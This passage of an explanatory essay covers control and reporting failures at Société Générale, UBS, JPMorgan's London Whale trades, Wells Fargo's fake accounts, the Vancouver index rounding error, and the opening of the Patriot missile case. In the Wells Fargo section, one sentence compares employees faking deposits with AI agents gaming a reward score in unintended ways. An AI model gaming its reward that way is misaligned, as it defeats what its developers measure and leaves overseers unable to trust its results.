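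No one monitored cancelled or modified trades, although Kerviel's method depended on cancelling hundreds of them. Trading volume had doubled in a year, and the middle office was short of staff. In January 2008 a finance employee emailed colleagues asking them to investigate some "hyper significant" amounts. He later described the email as "an excess of zealousness", because another team had already verified the amounts.

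Putting the alerts together would not necessarily have exposed Kerviel at once, because similar warning signs were common among people who were not committing this fraud. When the inspectors later searched the bank's trading activities for his techniques and for similar signs, they found 315 people who needed a closer look, and none had used his methods. They checked all 315 in less than four months, however, so even that many false alarms would have been manageable.

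### The alert that stayed open

At the end of 2007 Kerviel was hiding his €1.5 billion profit behind eight fictitious contracts with ClickOptions. In early January he changed the counterparty to Baader, a small German broker. Because the bank had no collateral agreement with Baader requiring either side to post cash as losses built up, the risk department's January 7 report showed a huge exposure. An employee asked Kerviel about it and later admitted she had not understood his answer. He cancelled the contracts on January 9, and the next day staff treated the problem as solved.

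The finance department, however, had received a copy of the data on January 8, and Kerviel could not remove trades from that copy by cancelling them later. On January 15, while using the copy to calculate the bank's risk-weighted assets, which determine how much capital a bank must hold, the department found that the contracts added about €3 billion to the total. Over the next three days several teams questioned Kerviel, who changed his story and forged another confirmation. A manager then proposed phoning the bank that Kerviel had named as the real counterparty. The call, on Saturday, January 19, revealed that the trade was fictitious.

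### Supervision, leave and profits

In July 2005, Kerviel's first manager caught him holding an unauthorized position of about €10 million. The manager reprimanded him informally but missed the fictitious trades that hid the position. The manager resigned in January 2007, and his replacement, Cordelle, started on April 1. In between, the desk's most senior trader approved most of the monthly results, and in March Kerviel approved those of his own main account. Over roughly the same period, Kerviel's hidden position grew from €850 million to more than €5 billion. He had begun building it before the manager's last day, so the vacancy cannot fully explain it.

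Cordelle had never run a trading desk. He checked the net position against the limit but did not consult the list of daily trades or the tool that broke down profits. The inspectors thought that consulting either one would have exposed the fraud. Rouyère knew that Cordelle was inexperienced but gave him little help.

Rouyère spoke to Kerviel four times about his reluctance to take leave. Kerviel cited his father's death, and Rouyère accepted the explanation. Banks want traders to take leave partly so that a colleague has to handle their positions. Kerviel told the judge that he usually cancelled his fictitious trades within three weeks, so a long absence would have put him at risk of discovery.

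Kerviel's official profit rose from €7 million in 2006 to €43 million in 2007, which was 59 percent of the desk's total. He attributed €25 million of it to buying rival banks' turbo warrants and hedging them, a business he had started in July. When Société Générale's inspectors reconstructed those trades, they could account for only about €3 million. His managers never asked for a similar analysis. He stood out less in the wider division, where 14 of 143 arbitrage traders earned more from trading with the bank's own money.

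Kerviel's bonus for 2006 was €60,000. He asked for €600,000 for 2007, and the bank granted half, according to International Business Times' *SocGen controls lacked depth*. None of the evidence shows that a superior avoided asking questions to protect a bonus.

Other signals reached the wrong people. By early November 2007, Kerviel's main account generated up to 60 percent of the deposits that the equity derivatives division owed its clearing firm in Frankfurt. The employees who received the daily figures did not know that the account was his. A monthly spreadsheet showed what these deposits cost each account, but it went only to an executive five levels above Kerviel, not to his two nearest managers, who might have recognized the problem. Ocasio's theory predicts this kind of misdirected report.

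### What his superiors knew

According to Mediapart, Kerviel insisted from the start that his superiors knew about his excesses, and they denied it to police and prosecutors. Société Générale states in *Les 10 points clés pour comprendre l'affaire Jérôme Kerviel* (2016) that he carefully concealed his positions with fictitious trades.

Kerviel's superiors did know that he made unauthorized bets within the day, which the desk called "spiel". A fellow trader testified that everyone on the desk knew Kerviel made these bets and won, and that he could make €400,000 in half a day. The trader said Cordelle was surprised by one such win and wanted to turn the practice into a trading system in 2008. The court accepted that managers tolerated small bets closed by evening, up to about €50 million. The desk and its parent group also exceeded their limit on 22 percent of working days in 2006 and 2007.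 This pattern resembles Vaughan's normalization of deviance.

Managers could have known about those bets without knowing about the €30 billion position. Kerviel told investigators that he had entered fictitious trades without telling his bosses, and that somebody in management would probably have made him reduce his June 2007 position if he had not hidden it. His account is hard to reconcile with the claim that managers knew the position's size and approved.

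The case that someone else knew is stronger for Kerviel's trading assistant, who belonged to the independent operations division and was supposed to be the first check on him. The assistant entered almost 15 percent of the fictitious trades. On December 31, 2007, he emailed Kerviel a figure of €1,464,129,513, very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors suspected collusion but could not question him because of the criminal investigation. The assistant said he had made large adjustments at Kerviel's request, to mask money that Kerviel claimed to owe a broker.

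The courts convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data, and sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended. The Paris court also ordered him to repay the full €4.9 billion. France's highest court, the Cour de cassation (2014), upheld the conviction but sent the question of damages to a court in Versailles because the Paris judges had ignored the bank's faults. In September 2016 the Versailles court set the loss at €4,915,610,154 and ordered Kerviel to pay €1 million, about 0.02 percent of that amount. Business Recorder's *French 'rogue trader' Kerviel must pay 1.0 million euros to bank* (2016) reported that the judges put most of the blame on the bank's "woefully inadequate" checks. The reduction does not confirm Kerviel's account of what his superiors knew, since a bank can be badly at fault for a fraud it doesn't know about.

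### UBS in 2011

Three years after Kerviel's exposure, the Swiss bank UBS lost $2.3 billion in London. Kweku Adoboli, a trader in exchange-traded funds, had hidden his index futures positions behind fictitious trades, some with delayed settlement dates and others with unnamed internal counterparties. The British regulator, the FSA, fined UBS £29.7 million. Its *Final Notice* (2012) records a settlement, for which UBS received a 30 percent discount, but it describes the failures in detail.

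UBS had tried to learn from Société Générale. In July 2008 it reviewed its own exposure to rogue trading and found no weakness that someone could exploit systematically for a long time. The reviewers did warn that reports on cancelled and amended trades were ineffective and that control staff did not challenge traders enough. They also suggested a separate review of exchange-traded funds. Adoboli began concealing trades that December.

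A second review, in December 2010, found these points resolved. UBS had a new computer system that sent supervisors reports and alerts, and it had dealt with the reluctance to challenge traders by means of "communication and training". The reviewers considered the separate look at exchange-traded funds unnecessary because a recent audit had covered the desk.

The new system was meant to fill a gap that had helped Kerviel. But after the desk changed managers in April 2011, the reports on its cancelled, amended and late fund trades still went to the previous supervisor. The reports on futures did not work until August 26, and then went only to the traders.

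Staff still closed discrepancies on the trader's word. The FSA described a culture of helping traders clear them. Junior employees did not investigate further, partly because they expected this desk to produce many discrepancies. In August 2011 Adoboli asked the finance division to temporarily leave a total of $1.6 billion in profits and losses out of his results, and a junior controller agreed without adequately challenging him. A committee discussed another discrepancy of 209 million Swiss francs and concluded that no money was at risk. Adoboli cleared it on August 31, two weeks before UBS discovered the loss.

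His managers did not ask about the profits either. The desk's revenue was $9 million in all of 2010 and $21 million in the first quarter of 2011. The managers had expected some increase because the desk had moved to a new division with higher risk limits, but revenue grew several times faster than the limits. When the desk exceeded its limit that summer, its supervisor congratulated the traders on the day's profit and reminded them to ask permission next time.

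## JPMorgan, 2012: risk limits broken in plain view

Leeson, Kerviel and Adoboli hid their positions from their employers. At JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, managers had authorized the trading that lost at least $6.2 billion in 2012, and they received daily reports on it. Bruno Iksil ran the positions from London for the Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Other traders called him the "London Whale" because his trades were large enough to move prices.

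The bank's management task force published its findings in January 2013. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, published in March by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, criticizes senior managers much more harshly. Iksil and three of his London colleagues declined to speak to the subcommittee, which could not compel them because they lived abroad. The subcommittee relied on emails, recorded phone calls and the bank's notes of its own interviews.

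### An order to cut risk

Iksil's portfolio consisted of credit derivatives, which work like insurance on corporate debt. The buyer pays a regular fee and receives compensation if a company fails to pay its debts. If the seller covers $100 million of debt for 1 percent a year, the fee is $1 million a year and the amount covered, $100 million, is called the notional size. The contract can gain or lose value even if no company defaults, because the market fee changes. If that fee rises to 1.2 percent with five years left, the seller earns $200,000 a year less than a new contract would pay, and has lost roughly $1 million.

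The CIO had started the portfolio to protect the bank against a downturn, and in late 2011 the portfolio made about $400 million on one bet. That December, senior managers told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, which would reduce the capital the bank had to hold. Selling the positions was the simplest way, but the traders expected that to be expensive. They kept most of the protection they had bought on weaker companies and tried to offset it by selling protection on stronger ones, which also brought in fees.

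The portfolio's net notional size grew from $51 billion in late 2011 to $157 billion in late March 2012, according to Financial Advisor's *JPMorgan Misled Investors, Dodged Regulators, Senate Report Says*. On $157 billion of simple five-year contracts, a rise of 0.1 percentage points in the fee would cost the seller almost $800 million. The real portfolio mixed contracts that partly offset each other, but the two sides did not move together as the traders had hoped. The bank still called the portfolio a hedge, but it had also become, on balance, a bet that companies would stay healthy, and in a downturn it would have lost money along with the bank's loans.

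The CIO reported losses of $100 million in January, $69 million in February and $550 million in March. On March 23, Ina Drew, who ran the office from New York, ordered the traders to stop. By then the positions were too big to sell quickly, and more than three quarters of the eventual loss came after the end of March.

### More than 330 breaches

The subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's risk limits and advisory thresholds between January 1 and April 30, 2012. The CIO used five kinds of risk measure, and the credit portfolio had broken the limits on all five by the end of March.

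One risk measure estimated how much the portfolio would gain or lose if the cost of protection rose by a hundredth of a percentage point. The figure was twice its limit in January, nearly four times the limit in early February and more than eleven times in mid-April. The CIO's risk staff knew about these breaches but argued that the measure was misleading because it added up contracts that behaved differently. They preferred a measure that estimated the effect of a 10 percent rise in the cost of protection. Their objection had some merit, but the portfolio soon broke the limit on that measure too.

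In February another calculation, used to set the bank's capital, put the possible loss over a year at $6.3 billion. A senior CIO risk manager said the numbers looked like "garbage", partly because they were two to three times higher than before. But the portfolio was growing fast, which was an obvious reason for the increase. The $6.3 billion was an estimate for a very bad year, not a forecast, so its closeness to the final loss is partly luck.

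Most of these warnings stayed inside the department. JPMorgan Chase's *CIO Task Force Update* (2012) acknowledged that the breaches were "addressed within CIO" and that problems had been poorly escalated. The CIO risk committee rarely met, according to the finance magazine *CFO*. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank's main federal regulator, also received notices of breaches but did not investigate them.

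The most important breach did reach top management. It concerned value at risk, or VaR, the loss that a portfolio should stay within on a stated share of days, which JPMorgan set at 95 percent. If a portfolio lost more than $10 million on only five of the last 100 days, its one-day VaR, estimated from those 100 days, is $10 million. VaR doesn't measure how large the losses could be on the other five days, so a portfolio that lost $12 million on each of them could have the same VaR as one that lost $500 million on each.

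On January 16 the CIO exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million and pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. The notices went to the most senior executives, including Jamie Dimon, the chief executive. A week later Dimon approved by email a temporary increase in the bank's limit to $140 million. According to the request, an improved model would soon reduce the CIO's VaR by 44 percent. The new model came into use at the end of January and the breach disappeared, while the traders kept adding to the position.

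### The new model

JPMorgan first reported that the CIO's average VaR for the quarter was $67 million. In May, after returning to the old model, it corrected the figure to $129 million.

A mathematician in the London office had built the new model. Work on it began well before the January breach, and it was partly meant to give a lower figure, because he thought the old model overstated the risk. But he reported to a trader, who told him on January 23 to keep up the pressure on the model's reviewers. They approved it after limited testing. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes the task force's finding that the model ran on a series of spreadsheets and that someone copied and pasted data from one to the next. That person reported to the model's creator. Some of the inputs were out of date, according to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan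 flaws should ring alarms everywhere*. When staff found an error early on, they treated it as a one-off.

Another error was in a formula, and Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) confirms that it lowered the reported VaR. The model needed to know how much certain market rates had moved, relative to their level. The mathematician meant to divide each change by the average of the old and new rates, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

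- Intended: (new − old) ÷ ((new + old) ÷ 2)
- Actual: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)

If a rate rises from 2 to 3 percent, the first formula gives 1 ÷ 2.5, or 40 percent, and the second gives 1 ÷ 5, or 20 percent. The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the spreadsheet halved every change it calculated. Halving the measured price changes makes a portfolio look about half as risky.

The task force could not establish that this mistake alone explained why the VaR halved. It did not know when the error had entered the spreadsheet or whether it affected every contract, and other features of the model also changed the result. There's no good evidence that anyone put the error there on purpose. But people tend to look harder for mistakes in a number they dislike, and the CIO had been hoping for a lower VaR.

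Drew later called one day's loss an eight-standard-deviation event. Under the bell curve that many risk models assume, a loss that large should happen once in several trillion years, so it is more likely that the model was wrong.

### Prices at the favorable end of the range

The contracts did not trade on an exchange with a single official price. Dealers quoted a lower price to sellers and a higher one to buyers, and the CIO normally recorded its positions near the midpoint. Suppose dealers quote $98 and $100 for a contract the bank owns. Recording it at $99.80 instead of $99 adds 80 cents to its reported value, or $80 million across 100 million contracts. The recorded price doesn't look false because it is still between the two quotes.

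From late January the London traders valued more and more positions at the end of the price range that made their losses look smaller. For several days in March a junior trader, Julien Grout, kept a spreadsheet of the difference between these values and the midpoints. On March 16 Iksil told a colleague on a recorded call, "There's no hope." The reported loss for the year was $161 million that day, but it would have been $593 million at midpoints.

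The CIO had a valuation control group, separate from the traders, to check their prices. In practice one person did most of the work, and only at the end of each month. The group accepted any price within an allowed range and corrected those outside it. This would catch a price that was far off on one contract, but not hundreds of acceptable prices that all erred in the same direction, because nobody added up the differences. Honest errors would have made some prices too high and others too low.

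In May the bank's controller found that the portfolio had been worth $512 million less at the end of March at midpoint prices than at the traders' prices. The controller's office still concluded that the traders' prices were consistent with industry practice. But in July the bank said that emails and recorded calls raised doubts about whether the traders had priced the positions honestly, and it cut its first-quarter profit by $459 million after tax.

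The firms on the other side of the trades had noticed sooner. They priced the contracts themselves to calculate the collateral due, and their disputes with the CIO reached $690 million. The disputes ended after the bank ordered the CIO to use midpoints from an independent service, as its investment bank already did. This was ordinary reconciliation and could have started in January.

Journalists reported Iksil's huge positions on April 6. On April 10, when London reopened after Easter, the CIO first estimated the day's loss at $6 million. Ninety minutes later, after an internal argument, it raised the estimate to about $400 million. On April 13, Dimon called the affair a "tempest in a teapot" when speaking to analysts. By then the portfolio had lost more than $1 billion.

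### Did JPMorgan normalize deviance?

In some ways the record resembles Vaughan's account of NASA. Breaches became routine, staff handled them through the proper procedure, and a signed approval allowed the bank to exceed its own limit. Managers may also have learned from the 2011 profit to think the portfolio was better than its risk figures suggested.

But NASA's damaged shuttles kept returning safely, whereas the CIO lost money in each of the first three months of 2012. NASA's engineers also studied the damage, while the CIO's risk staff spent much of their effort on whether the risk measures were right. Vaughan's theory may help explain why the risk staff and senior managers were so calm, but it does not fit the traders, who were not surprised by the losses. At the end of January Iksil had suggested that they stop adding to the portfolio and let the contracts run out, and in March the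 traders were disguising the portfolio's losses.

In the VaR episode, the bank replaced a risk measure when its results were unwelcome. Replacing a measure can be reasonable, since risk models are often wrong. It was dangerous here because people who would benefit from a lower number built the new model, hurried its approval and ran it, and the bank then relied on the new figure alone. The bank could have used both models for a few months and asked somebody outside the CIO to explain the gap. That question would have been hard to avoid, because the position was growing while the new model showed its risk falling by half.

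### The bank's explanation and the subcommittee's

The task force put most of the blame on the CIO. In its view, the traders had a poor strategy, Drew and her managers supervised them badly, and the risk staff lacked the skill and standing to stop them. Executives elsewhere in the bank trusted the CIO too much, and it did not fully inform them. The findings, as quoted by CFO, say Dimon "could have better tested his reliance on what he was told." JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2013) records that the board called the losses a "serious mistake" and cut Dimon's pay for 2012 from $23 million to $11.5 million.

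Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, called the task force's work an "inside job", citing a passage that said the task force's views on Dimon matched his own conclusions. The board's committee conducted separate interviews with the help of its own lawyers, but it agreed with the substance of the task force's findings.

The subcommittee argued that the bank as a whole had ignored its own warnings and then misled investors and regulators about them. Senator John McCain, the subcommittee's senior Republican, accused JPMorgan of hiding losses by misstating the value of its derivatives. The bank had also told the public that the portfolio was a hedge and that its risk managers had been fully involved.

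The bank's explanation is most convincing for the false prices. Executives in New York who read that the portfolio had lost $161 million had no easy way to know that the real figure was closer to $600 million, and nothing in the record shows that Dimon knew. The explanation is weak for the VaR breach, since Dimon received the notice and approved the higher limit. This reporting failure was unusual because the news reached him within days, when he could have stopped the trading, but it came with an assurance that a better model would soon end the breach.

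In September 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay $920 million to American and British regulators and admitted that it had broken securities law. Prosecutors charged Grout and his supervisor, Javier Martin-Artajo, with hiding the losses, but dropped the case in 2017 because they no longer thought they could rely on Iksil's testimony. The board responded more directly to what had happened in January by asking for regular reports on important limit breaches and on the approval of new models, and by telling the internal auditors to examine the risk department as well as the traders.

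## Wells Fargo, 2002 to 2016: thousands of employees gaming one target

The misconduct at Wells Fargo, a large American retail bank, consisted of small acts by thousands of branch employees, whereas a handful of traders ran up the losses at Barings, Société Générale and JPMorgan. Wells Fargo judged branch employees by the number of accounts they sold, so they opened accounts that customers had not asked for. PwC, working for the bank, later counted about 3.5 million potentially unauthorized accounts opened between January 2009 and September 2016. From 2011 to early 2016 the bank dismissed about 5,300 people over such practices, but it kept the sales targets until October 2016.

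The fullest account is Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), which the bank's independent directors commissioned from a law firm. In January 2020 the bank's regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), accused five former executives in its *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition*, which contains allegations but also quotes sworn testimony. A month later the bank agreed to pay $3 billion and admitted the facts listed in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*. The directors' findings about the board itself need the most caution. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) pointed out that ISS, a firm that advises shareholders, had opposed the re-election of all four directors who led the investigation.

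### The target

Wells Fargo told investors that its strength was "cross-selling," which it measured by the number of products per household. It aimed for eight, under the slogan "Going for Gr-Eight," and reported 6.16 at the end of 2013. Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network from 2002 and the whole retail division from 2007, turned this aim into sales goals for regions, branches and individual bankers. The goals rose every year until 2013. Her staff called them "50/50 plans" because they expected only half of the regions to meet them.

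Managers tracked sales daily and ranked branches against each other. In early 2012, a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who made 13 could earn $800. These bonuses were small compared with the risk of being fired for cheating, but employees could also be fired for selling too little. The bank dismissed about 8,520 people for poor sales performance between 2011 and September 2016, according to the OCC, more than it dismissed for cheating. Employees who confessed usually blamed sales pressure and seldom mentioned bonuses.

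Each year's goals started from the previous year's sales, including the fake ones. Suppose a branch can make 1,000 genuine sales a year and must increase its sales by 10 percent annually, the minimum Tolstedt demanded of one manager in 2002. The staff need 100 fake sales in the first year, 210 in the second and 949 in the seventh, when almost half of all sales are fake. If they had reported only their genuine sales in the first year, the next goal would have been 1,100 again.

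In 2004, Tolstedt wrote to a colleague that paying bankers for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble."

### How the cheating spread

The bank gave employees credit for a new account only if the account held a minimum deposit, at one time $100. Some employees who opened accounts without permission therefore moved money into them from the customer's existing account, and often moved it back soon afterwards. The bank called this "simulated funding." Others created PINs for debit cards that customers didn't know they had, to claim credit for online banking as well. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts, and the manager's husband had 21.

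The deposit rule was meant to ensure quality, but employees faked the deposits too. AI agents rewarded for a score can also find ways to raise it that their developers did not intend.

No single ringleader organized the misconduct. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that ended in a dismissal or resignation. Only nine contained an employee's accusation that a district manager had explicitly directed the misconduct, although staff often accused their own branch managers. Employees took their methods with them when they changed jobs. One East Coast manager had learned on the West Coast to present debit cards as an automatic part of an account.

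Headquarters helped spread the cheating without ordering it. Arizona rose from last to first in the sales rankings within two years, partly through intense pressure and the sale of duplicate accounts. Tolstedt held up Arizona's regional head as a model, and other regional leaders went there to study her techniques.

Wells Fargo bankers needed little concealment, unlike Leeson, who needed a secret account, and Kerviel, who forged emails. The computer system let them open an account without evidence that the customer had agreed. If nobody put money into an account, the bank generally closed it within 60 to 90 days, and only 1.7 percent of such accounts incurred fees that it did not reverse, so most customers had little reason to complain.

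The fake accounts also barely changed the figure that executives watched. When the directors' consultants excluded all the unfunded and suspicious accounts they could identify, cross-sell fell by at most 0.04 products per household. The Department of Justice called the inflation "substantial", but it also counted accounts that customers had accepted and hardly used. The share of new accounts that received a real deposit was a better warning. The bank tracked this share too, and it fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012.

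### What happened to the warnings

In 2002 the bank discovered that almost everyone at a Colorado branch had been "gaming," its word for faking sales to meet goals. Its insurance normally required it to dismiss any employee known to be dishonest. That would have removed most of the branch's staff, so the bank obtained an exception from the insurer.

Two years later an internal investigator reported that gaming cases had risen from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680 in 2004. Staff felt they could not meet their goals honestly and feared for their jobs. The investigator recommended reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had sharply cut dismissals for gaming by changing their incentive schemes. The chief auditor, a senior lawyer and several personnel managers received the report. In December a task force sent Tolstedt a memo about its work that omitted these findings.

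This reporting failure can't explain the next twelve years. In another 2004 message, an investigations manager wanted Tolstedt to be "constantly aware of this growing plague." In 2020, the bank admitted that the division's senior leaders had known about the cheating and its cause.

Complaints to the bank's ethics hotline increased every year from 2006 to 2014, and nearly half of the cases that investigators took up concerned sales. By January 2010 the regulator knew of about 700 whistleblower complaints about gaming. According to the OCC's *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017), examiners asked Tolstedt about the number, and she replied that the bank's culture encouraged valid complaints, which the bank then investigated and resolved. The review found no evidence that the examiners looked into the cause of the complaints.

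Her answer had some logic, since a trusted hotline does attract more calls. The examiners could have tested it by reading a sample of the complaints to see whether they described the same problem. Instead they mostly checked that the bank had a process for handling complaints.

By 2012 regional managers were telling Tolstedt that the goals produced "junk" accounts. Lisa Stevens, who ran the West Coast branches, also told Michael Loughlin, the bank's chief risk officer. Tolstedt ordered Stevens to stop talking to Loughlin and to "toe the line." Loughlin could not order changes in Tolstedt's division, and the division's own risk officer, Claudia Russ Anderson, reported to Tolstedt.

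The Los Angeles Times reported in October 2013 that the bank had fired about 30 local employees for cheating. In December it described the pressure behind the cheating, drawing on interviews with 35 current and former employees in nine states. The bank's investigators had been hearing the same explanation for at least nine years.

That month the bank paused its only active search for suspicious accounts until about July 2014. The OCC alleges that the bank did this to limit dismissals. The head of personnel gave the directors a better reason, the fear that the bank was firing people without looking for the cause. Both motives seem to have played a part. In November another executive had written of wanting to limit the damage from further dismissals, "hoping the LA Times story doesn't become national." This is more direct evidence of an incentive failure than anything in the records of Barings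 or Société Générale.

### When the board knew

According to the Wells Fargo directors, managers first described sales practices to the board as a noteworthy risk in February 2014. In May 2015 the board's risk committee heard that the bank had dismissed 230 people after an investigation that began in Southern California. The division's true totals, including resignations, were 1,229 in 2013 and 1,293 in 2014. A draft for the meeting had stated that about 1 percent of staff lost their jobs this way each year, but the figure was removed during a conference call. Nobody the lawyers interviewed could remember why. Emails suggest that Russ Anderson, with Tolstedt's support, had called it unreliable. The directors learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the bank's settlements with regulators in September 2016.

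The OCC review found, however, that since 2005 the board had regularly received reports showing that sales violations were the largest category of hotline cases and dismissals. The directors acknowledge that papers for their audit committee had mentioned gaming since at least 2002. Gaming appeared alongside embezzlement and expense fraud in quarterly reports of 50 to 150 pages, and was rarely mentioned in the summary.

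Ocasio's theory of attention fits this well, because the number reached the board through a channel meant for other business. It also partly excuses the directors, but they could have asked why one kind of complaint led the list for nine years. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, accused them of playing down their own role.

### One employee at a time

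Each department handled its own part of a case. Investigators decided whether an employee had broken the rules. Lawyers estimated how much a dismissed employee might win in court, which was little, since all the sales cases over a year and a half had settled for less than $1 million in total. Auditors checked whether the bank caught and dismissed offenders, and they rated that process "Effective" in December 2013, the month of the second newspaper article.

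All of this could be done competently without anyone asking why so many people were cheating. The personnel department had much of the data but no system for combining it. Combining the alerts at Société Générale would have pointed to one trader, whereas combining the data at Wells Fargo would have shown thousands of people, many of them strangers to each other, giving the same excuse. The excuse, which an investigations manager called a "standard line" in 2009, was that they could either follow the rules and be fired for missing their goals or cheat and hope to escape notice.

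Dismissing the employee closed the case, and the replacement faced the same goals. At least 30 percent of the division's staff left each year, so there were always new employees to pressure.

### The 1 percent argument

In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, asked how many people the bank dismissed for sales violations. The answer was about 1,000 a year, or 1 percent of the division. Stumpf was pleased because he took this to mean the other 99 percent were behaving properly. Matthew Raphaelson, who oversaw the sales goals, found it "mind boggling" that the figure was so low and thought it showed the staff were unusually ethical.

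The share of employees dismissed for cheating is the share who cheat multiplied by the chance of being caught. The bank would dismiss 1 percent of its staff if 1 percent cheated and it caught them all, if 10 percent cheated and it caught one in ten, or if half cheated and it caught one in fifty. To tell which was true, Stumpf needed to know how likely the bank was to catch a cheater.

The evidence suggests the chance of getting caught was small. Until about 2012, the bank caught people only if a customer or colleague reported them. After that, it also searched for transfers typical of simulated funding. According to the OCC, about 30,000 employees a month showed this pattern in the second half of 2014, and the bank referred only the top 0.01 percent, or about three people, for investigation.

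This rule largely fixed the number of referrals in advance. If all 30,000 employees had made twice as many suspicious transfers, the bank would still have referred three. In April 2015 it expanded referrals to the top 0.05 percent, and they rose to between 15 and 18 a month. Because the new threshold caused the increase, managers could not tell from it whether cheating had become more common.

A suspicious transfer may be innocent, since a customer can put money into a new account and then change their mind. The OCC's estimate that hundreds of thousands of employees cheated depends on how many of the flagged transfers were fake, and the bank admitted only to thousands. But even if nine in ten flagged employees were innocent, about 3,000 a month were faking deposits, a thousand times as many as the bank referred.

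An accidental experiment also suggests that cheating was common. In 2013 the bank's security chief described setting up a few undercover accounts for fictitious customers to help the police. Within 24 hours two employees had ordered debit cards for these customers and falsely recorded that they had spoken to them. A few accounts can't show how common cheating was, but the bank could have estimated this by asking a random sample of customers whether they had agreed to their new accounts.

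Stumpf repeated the 1 percent argument in May 2015 and added that about two thirds of those dismissed had only gamed the monitoring, for example by changing phone numbers. But employees changed the numbers to stop the bank from reaching customers who might complain. The cases he discounted were evidence that the monitoring was missing things.

The managers had some evidence for their claim that conditions were improving. Allegations and the number of accounts with signs of simulated funding both fell after 2013, and by 2016 more than 95 percent of new accounts received a real deposit. The bank had begun lowering its sales goals in 2013, so the improvement fits the view that the goals had caused the problem.

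### Retaliation and the executives' defense

Wells Fargo relied heavily on tips to catch cheating, so it matters whether employees suffered for speaking up. By April 2017 the directors' lawyers had found no pattern of retaliation, but their review was small and unfinished. They had examined ten case files from a list of 115 possible whistleblower cases, and only three of the 11 former employees they approached agreed to talk. The bank's outside lawyers checked the files of 885 people who had faced discipline within a year of calling the hotline or had told journalists about retaliation. They flagged concerns in eight files. A manager who punishes a complainer is unlikely to write down the reason, so the lack of evidence in a file is only a weak sign that no retaliation occurred. Tolstedt's order to Stevens shows that even a senior manager could be told to keep quiet.

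Tolstedt declined to speak to the directors' lawyers and refused to answer the OCC's substantive questions, citing her right against self-incrimination. The directors thought she and Russ Anderson had probably withheld information so they could deal with the problem in their own way, and had not meant to encourage cheating. Stumpf, who had written in 2015 that the problem was "not systemic," later testified that it had been systemic since the early 2000s.

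The auditors argued that their job was to test controls and that the business was responsible for finding root causes. The regulator did not accept this defense. In January 2025, the OCC (2025) announced enforcement actions against Russ Anderson and two former audit executives for unsafe or unsound practices. According to the OCC, eight other former executives had already paid a total of $43.2 million in penalties.

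## Software errors that grew unseen: a stock index, a missile battery and Knight Capital

In the bank cases, somebody was hiding something or stood to lose by asking questions. A runaway internal process can also start with an ordinary programming mistake that benefits nobody. One made a Canadian stock exchange's index wrong for 22 months. Another made a missile battery lose its aim over about four days, and a third led a New Jersey broker to accidentally buy and sell billions of dollars of shares in 45 minutes.

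### The Vancouver index, 1982 to 1983

The Vancouver Stock Exchange introduced a share index in January 1982 with a starting value of 1,000. On Friday, November 25, 1983, the index closed at 524.811. On Monday morning it stood at 1098.892, with no trading in between, because consultants had corrected an error in how the exchange calculated it.

The computer scientist Robert Floyd (1985), in *Many a nickle makes a muckle*, quotes the Toronto Star's explanation. The exchange calculated each new value to four decimal places, then dropped the last digit instead of rounding. A result of 847.3129 became 847.312, and the next calculation started from there. Each loss was tiny, but every one lowered the index and carried over to the next value.

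The dropped digit could be anything from 0 to 9, with an average of 4.5, so each update lost 0.00045 points on average. According to the Star, there were often as many as 3,000 updates a day. If the exchange averaged 2,800 updates a day and 21 trading days a month, the losses add up as follows:

- Per day: 0.00045 × 2,800 = 1.26 points
- Over 22 months: 1.26 × 21 × 22 ≈ 582 points

The actual error was 574.081 points.

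Rounding to the nearest digit would have avoided almost all of this error, because the loss from dropping a 3 cancels out the gain from rounding up a 7. But 5s don't cancel out if they are always rounded up, which would have made the index about 65 points too high by November 1983. Rounding half of them down would probably have kept the error under a point.

The error took between 0.1 and 0.3 percent off the index each day, which is well within a stock market's normal movement. After a year the index stood at 725 when it should have been 960. The correct figure had also fallen, so 725 could be mistaken for the result of a bad year.

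The published index should have looked stranger over the following ten months, when it lost another 200 points while the correct index rose to 1,099. Szpiro (2006) points out in *The Secret Life of Numbers* that the average value of the stocks had increased by some 10 percent since the index began. An investor with a broad range of Vancouver shares would therefore have made money while the index fell by nearly half.

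Investors could see that mismatch, but without a second index they could not prove that the first was wrong. The Vancouver exchange was the only source of its index, whereas at Barings the Singapore exchange kept its own record of Leeson's trades and demanded money for them. Share prices were public, so anyone could have recalculated the index, but they would have had to combine about 1,500 prices by hand to check a number that few people had reason to doubt. A second computer running the same program would not have caught the error.

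The exchange itself could easily have checked the index by recalculating it once a month directly from closing share prices, without using its previous value. After the first month, the recalculated index would have differed from the published one by about 20 points. This is a form of reconciliation in which a separate calculation takes the place of the independent party.

### The Patriot battery at Dhahran, February 1991

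On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an American Patriot air defense missile battery protecting the air base at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia did not fire at an incoming Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit an Army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office, which audits the US government for Congress, attributed the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time.

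When the radar detects something that looks like a Scud, the computer calculates a region of the sky, called the range gate, where a Scud should appear next. The gate's position depends on the missile's speed and the time of the last radar detection. The computer keeps tracking the object as a Scud only if it appears inside the gate, so if the gate is in the wrong place, the computer filters out the real missile.

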